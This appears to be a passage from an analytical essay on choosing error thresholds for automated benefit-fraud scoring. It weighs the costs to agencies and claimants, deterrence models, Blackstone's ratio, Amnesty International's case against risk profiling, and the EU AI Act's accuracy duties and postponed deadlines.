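Of the benefit agencies, only Austria's employment service clearly favoured false negatives over false positives, even though it would have paid for the wasted course places itself. Most of the others chose thresholds that left someone else to bear the consequences of errors.

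### The agency's costs and the claimant's

Suppose that wrongly flagging an honest claim costs the agency €50 in staff time and costs the claimant another €450 in late rent, borrowing and worry. A missed wrong claim costs the agency €1,000. By the cost rule, an agency that looks only at its own budget should flag every claim with more than a 4.8% chance of being wrong (50 / 1,050). If it also counts the claimant's loss, it should flag only claims above 33% (500 / 1,500). Whatever the figures, any cost the agency leaves out of C_FP lowers the threshold.

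In the example of 100,000 claims, the low threshold flags 9,420 claims that the high one does not, and 6.4% of them are wrong. The agency that looks only at its budget picks the low threshold because 6.4% is above its break-even rate of 4.8%, while the other agency, whose break-even rate is 33%, picks the high one. The low threshold saves the agency €159,000 and costs honest claimants €3.97 million.

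Even this may favour too low a threshold. Money paid on a wrong claim isn't entirely lost to society, because a household, often a poor one, spends it. If society loses only half of the €1,000, the right threshold rises to 50%. But when the benefit budget is fixed, a wrong payment may leave less for another claimant, and then the full €1,000 is a fair estimate of the loss.

An agency that had to pay each wrongly flagged claimant €450 would face the same costs as society, so it would choose the high threshold in its own interest. The Dutch state did pay, but only years after officials had chosen how to run the checks. In the United States, Congress charges states for payment errors but not for wrongful refusals, which encourages a lower threshold. Companies that sell AI models lose some customers when they block too much, so they bear part of the cost even without a law.

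Voters could in principle make an agency count the claimant's loss, but the theoretical evidence isn't encouraging. Mungan, Oytana and Obidzinski model how courts decide liability and find that legal processes shaped by electoral pressure convict more often than is optimal, though less often than would deter the most crime. The same pressure may well be stronger on a benefit office, because most voters probably don't expect to live on welfare, whereas any of them might one day stand trial.

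### Which errors anyone sees

At the low threshold, the agency in the example investigates 11,400 claims and finds that 1,600 are wrong. It can calculate its precision from these figures but not its recall, because nobody investigated the other 88,600 claims. Those include 400 wrong claims, but the agency's figures would be the same if they included 4,000.

Research on criminal justice has a similar gap. In *When the 'Not-Guilty' Falsely Pass for Innocent*, Laudan (2015) counts more than two dozen careful studies of how often courts convict innocent people, but virtually no well-designed studies of how often they acquit guilty people. Lawyers still commonly believe that wrongful acquittals are about ten times as frequent as wrongful convictions.

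Checking only some people also distorts what an agency believes about groups. Suppose two districts each have 1,000 claims, of which 10% are wrong. Staff check 300 claims in one district and 100 in the other, and find 30 wrong claims and 10. Someone who looks only at these totals will conclude that wrong claims are three times as common in the first district and send more inspectors there. An analyst can avoid this mistake by comparing the share of checks that found a wrong claim, which is 10% in both districts, but not if the only surviving record is a list of known offenders. Amnesty International's *Automating Suspicion* (2026) describes how such findings can become training data for the next model.

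When an agency withholds help, it also misses many of its false positives, because no one reviews a case again unless the person affected complains. Only about 8% of the Dutch claimants the risk model selected lodged an objection. The rate among wronged parents was presumably higher, since many of the others had nothing to object to. If it were also 8%, 100 successful objections would imply nearly 1,300 mistakes.

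The remedy is to check some people at random, including people the system did not flag. This takes many checks, because at the low threshold only about one unflagged claim in 220 is wrong. With 500 random checks, the agency would find two or three wrong claims on average and would have a one-in-ten chance of finding none. With 5,000, it would typically find about 23 and could estimate that it had missed between 240 and 560 wrong claims. Nearly all of those 5,000 people would have done nothing wrong, so random checks are defensible only if they are mild, such as a phone call with no interruption in payments.

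An agency can randomly sample the people it refused as well as those it paid, and reopen the refused files without waiting for an appeal. American states sample both groups every year, which is why the food benefit programme has error figures that the European systems lack. Neither sample includes people who never applied, who can be found only through household surveys.

Random checks also can't correct bad labels, as the Dutch case showed. Amnesty International points out that random selection removes bias from the choice of whom to check, but not from what officials count as a violation.

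### When false positives deter cheating

The calculations so far leave out deterrence. If a low threshold makes more people expect the agency to catch them, fewer will cheat, and that might justify some wrongful flags. Png (1986) worked out when this is true. *Judicial Errors and Crime Deterrence* (Rizzolli and Stanca, 2012) restates the model, in which a person compares the expected result of breaking a rule with the expected result of obeying it. The expected result of obeying is worse if the authorities sometimes punish innocent people.

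Write g for what a claimant would gain by cheating and f for the penalty, and suppose for now that everyone the system flags pays it. A cheat gains g and pays f with a probability equal to the recall. An honest claimant gains nothing and pays f with a probability equal to the false positive rate. Cheating pays when

g − recall × f > −(false positive rate) × f, that is, when g > (recall − false positive rate) × f.

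With a penalty of €2,000, the two thresholds from the example and a third, much lower one give these results:

| Threshold | Recall | False positive rate | Deters gains up to | Penalties on honest claimants |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| High | 50% | 1% | €980 | €1.96 million |
| Low | 80% | 10% | €1,400 | €19.6 million |
| Very low | 95% | 60% | €700 | €117.6 million |

The low threshold deters more cheating than the high one, so the defence has some merit. But the very low threshold deters less than either, although it catches nearly every cheat, because it also penalises most honest claimants. If cheats and honest claimants were penalised at the same rate, cheating would be profitable whatever the penalty.

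Group investigations can weaken the incentive to be honest. When the Dutch benefits office stopped the allowance of every client of a suspected childminding agency, honest and dishonest parents there faced the same risk. Such a policy may lead parents to avoid the agency, but it gives those who use it no reason to be honest.

Recall minus the false positive rate, the quantity in the formula, is Youden's J. As the Austrian case showed, it is highest when the cut-off equals the base rate. If 2% of claims are wrong, maximum deterrence therefore means flagging every claim with more than a 2% chance of being wrong, including many that are 97% likely to be correct. Few people would accept that, so deterrence can be one reason to lower a threshold but can't determine where to set it.

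A larger penalty can replace a lower threshold. At the high threshold, a penalty of about €2,860 would deter gains up to €1,400, the same as a €2,000 penalty at the low threshold. Honest claimants would lose €2.8 million in total instead of €19.6 million, but each of the 980 people wrongly penalised would lose €860 more. Deterring a gain of €10,000 would take a penalty of about €20,400, and those 980 people would each owe that much. Poor families couldn't pay it, so raising the penalty would probably stop adding deterrence well below that amount.

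The model assumes that losing €1 matters equally however much money a person has. Rizzolli and Stanca show that if people are risk-averse, wrongful punishment weakens deterrence more than wrongful acquittal does, because an innocent person pays the penalty without a cheat's gain to offset it. Suppose someone has €3,000, could gain €1,000 by cheating and faces a €2,000 penalty. On the common assumption that losing half of one's money hurts equally whatever the amount, raising the false positive rate by one percentage point weakens deterrence as much as raising the false negative rate by about 1.6 points.

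They also tested this in a laboratory experiment in which participants chose whether to steal from one another under different probabilities of the two errors. Both errors increased theft, and wrongful punishment increased it more. The difference disappeared once they held the expected benefit of stealing constant, so they found no sign of a separate distaste for injustice. Students stealing small sums may behave differently from parents filling in forms, but the result suggests that the symmetric formula is, if anything, too favourable to low thresholds.

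Some economists dispute that wrongful convictions weaken deterrence. Rizzolli and Stanca report Henrik Lando's argument that convicting the wrong person for a real robbery doesn't weaken deterrence, since this could happen to someone whether or not they commit one themselves. This argument seldom applies to benefit cases, where the usual error is to see an offence where there was none. Isaac Ehrlich observed that a wrongful conviction may even frighten would-be offenders who believe it is correct. This effect lasts only until the public learns of the error.

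A person who fears a wrongful penalty may also choose not to claim. Rizzolli and Stanca credit Kaplow and Shavell's *Accuracy in the Determination of Liability* (1994) with the point that legal errors discourage people from useful activities. In the example, the expected penalty for an honest claimant is €200 at the low threshold and €20 at the high one, so an eligible person whose benefit is worth €150 would be better off not claiming at the low threshold. The agency might take the drop in claims as a sign that it had deterred fraud.

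Deterrence also works only on people who choose to cheat. Most wrong payments in American food benefits are unintentional, and a parent who forgets to report an income change isn't weighing gains against penalties. If only a quarter of the wrong claims in the example were deliberate, the low threshold would still penalise all 9,800 honest claimants to influence a few hundred people.

### How many guilty for one innocent

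Many lawyers would object to this way of reasoning. The English jurist William Blackstone wrote in the 1760s that it is "better that ten guilty persons escape, than that one innocent suffer". If this means that punishing one innocent person is ten times as bad as letting one guilty person escape, acting is justified only when the chance of guilt is above 10/11, or about 91%.

A court that convicts only when guilt is at least 91% likely won't necessarily free ten guilty people for each innocent one it convicts. Suppose two agencies each have 2,000 wrong claims and flag only claims that are at least 91% likely to be wrong. One has a weak model that finds 200 of the wrong claims. It misses 1,800 and flags at most 20 correct ones, so it makes 90 or more misses for each wrongful flag. The other has a strong model that finds 1,800. It misses 200 and may flag up to 178 correct claims, which would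 be close to one miss for each wrongful flag. The ratio of errors depends on the model and the base rate as well as on the standard, so a critic can't infer from it how an agency weighs the two mistakes.

Rizzolli and Saraceno (2009), in *Better that X guilty persons escape than that one innocent suffer*, give an economic reason for Blackstone's preference that doesn't appeal to justice. They argue that punishing people is expensive, so a wrongful conviction wastes money as well as weakening deterrence, while a wrongful acquittal saves the cost of prison. The later version (Rizzolli and Saraceno, 2013) quotes the American judge Richard Posner, who thought it probably takes several wrongful acquittals to do as much social harm as one wrongful conviction. This argument gives little support for protecting benefit claimants, because stopping an allowance saves the state money immediately. The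 case for protecting them has to rest on what they lose.

The burden of proof determines what happens when there isn't enough evidence either way. Suppose 100 claimants don't answer a letter, and 90 of them are entitled to their money. If claimants must prove their entitlement, the agency stops all 100 payments and makes 90 false positives. If the agency must prove that a claim is wrong, it stops none and makes ten false negatives. The choice between these rules can matter more than any score cut-off.

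Asking claimants for information makes practical sense because they know their own rent and working hours, and nobody could run a benefit without asking for something. The case is weaker when the state already holds the information in its tax records, or when many honest people can't get the required document. In the United States, the Supreme Court ruled in *Goldberg v. Kelly* (1970) that welfare recipients must have a hearing before their payments stop. In *Mathews v. Eldridge* (1976), it ruled that disability benefits could be stopped without a prior hearing. The judges weighed what the claimant stood to lose, the risk of a wrongful decision and how much extra safeguards would reduce it, and the burden on the government. This resembles the cost rule with the claimant's loss included, although the judges put no numbers on it.

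### The case for banning risk profiling

Amnesty International rejects weighing false positives against false negatives when the state's suspicion falls more heavily on some groups. *Automating Suspicion*, which draws on 133 scholarly publications, defines risk profiling as estimating how likely people are to break a law or rule. It asks states to prohibit the practice in social security, migration and law enforcement, whether the profiles come from data or from rules that people wrote, and even when an official makes the final decision. The ban would cover the Dutch childcare model and Smart Check. It probably wouldn't cover the Austrian forecasts, because they estimated people's job prospects and not how likely they were to break a rule.

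No state observes the risk of fraud directly, so developers use substitutes such as mistakes on forms, as the Dutch benefits office did. Amnesty argues that past data reflect past discrimination, so a profile will select disadvantaged groups more often even without using nationality or race. International law allows such unequal treatment only for very strong reasons, and the EU's Court of Justice has refused to accept purely budgetary ones. On this argument, states must bear the cost, including the cost of benefits they pay by mistake.

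Amnesty also says that human review doesn't solve the problem, because the unequal treatment happens earlier, when the system selects someone. The Austrian courts, applying Article 22 of the GDPR, asked who makes the final decision, but Amnesty's objection would apply even if advisers routinely overruled the score.

Defenders of profiling answer that caseworkers also make mistakes when they choose whom to investigate, as Amsterdam found when it tested its own. Instead of profiling or caseworkers' hunches, Amnesty wants fraud investigations to start from concrete evidence about an individual, and it wants random selection where states need general checks. It also recommends simpler procedures and help desks to reduce honest mistakes. In May 2026, a Dutch state commission on discrimination and racism called on authorities to replace data-driven profiling with fair alternatives such as random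 selection. According to Amnesty, the commission found little convincing evidence that profiling is more efficient.

The better the model, the more a state gives up by choosing claims to check at random. The high threshold in the example flags 1,980 claims and finds 1,000 wrong ones. If staff checked 1,980 claims at random, they would find about 40 wrong ones and check about 1,940 honest people, about twice as many as with the model. At €1,000 a claim, the state would lose about €960,000 by missing the other wrong claims. Amnesty's complaint that profiling produces an alarming number of false positives is therefore a weak argument for random checks, which produce more false positives for the same number of checks whenever the model has any skill.

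The better argument for random selection is that a model can concentrate its errors on one group. Random selection gives every claimant a 2% chance of a check. The model gives honest claimants a 1% chance on average, but suppose it flags 3% of the honest people in one quarter of the population and about 0.3% of those in the rest. Honest people in that quarter would be better off with random checks, and other honest people would be worse off. Someone who thinks the state owes each honest person the same treatment can reasonably prefer random selection, even though it wrongly checks more people and catches fewer cheats.

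Amnesty's standard is so demanding that most routine checks would fail it. For example, it says that selecting people with duplicate benefit claims for fraud checks includes too many people, since only a small proportion are likely to be guilty. Amnesty also cites research finding that more resources do more good than better prediction, but that research is largely about whom to help, not whom to investigate.

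Much of the disagreement is about whether a check is itself a harm. Amnesty says that extra scrutiny treats a person as a suspect, whatever the official intends. An agency that sends a polite request for a payslip may think this is an exaggeration, but a Dutch parent who lost a year's allowance after such a letter would disagree.

### What the EU AI Act requires

The EU's AI Act, adopted in 2024, doesn't ban the scoring of benefit claimants, but it classes as high-risk any AI system that public authorities use to judge whether people are eligible for essential benefits, or to grant, reduce, revoke or reclaim them. Article 15 requires such systems to reach "an appropriate level of accuracy" and their makers to declare that level and the metrics they used. The Act sets no maximum false positive rate and no ratio of false positives to false negatives. It also largely leaves the choice of metric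 to the maker, who might declare only overall accuracy. If 2% of claimants should be flagged, an agency that flags nobody scores 98% on that measure.

Other duties relate more closely to who bears the consequences of errors. Makers must test their systems against metrics and probabilistic thresholds they defined in advance. Before first using a high-risk system, a public body must assess which groups the system is likely to affect and how it could harm them. Either duty could produce the kind of written record that nobody in Poland or the Netherlands had. But an agency could satisfy both duties with either the low or the high threshold from the example.

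Some systems fall outside the Act because its definition of AI isn't meant to cover software that only follows rules written by people. The Act probably wouldn't have covered Poland's points formula or the fixed warning signs that the Dutch office designed after abandoning its model. Amnesty's proposed ban covers rule-based profiling for this sort of reason.

The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), known as the Digital Omnibus on AI, postponed the duties for benefit systems, which were due to start on 2 August 2026. The regulation entered into force on 27 July, according to the Future of Life Institute's *AI Act Documents*. The duties now apply from 2 December 2027, according to the October 2026 update of European Parliament Research's *AI Act* (2025).

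The delay happened partly because the technical standards weren't ready. A maker who follows an official European standard can presume that its system complies with the matching part of the Act, so the standards will largely determine what "appropriate" accuracy means. The standards bodies missed deadlines in April and August 2025. By October 2026, they had published one standard, on how AI providers should manage quality, and were still working on the rest.

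Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the Act's demands on high-risk systems excessive and calls the 2026 changes "more cosmetic than real" because they gave more time to comply but left the demands largely unchanged. Benefit agencies with older software may have even longer, because the 2024 text gave public authorities until August 2030 to make high-risk systems already in use comply.
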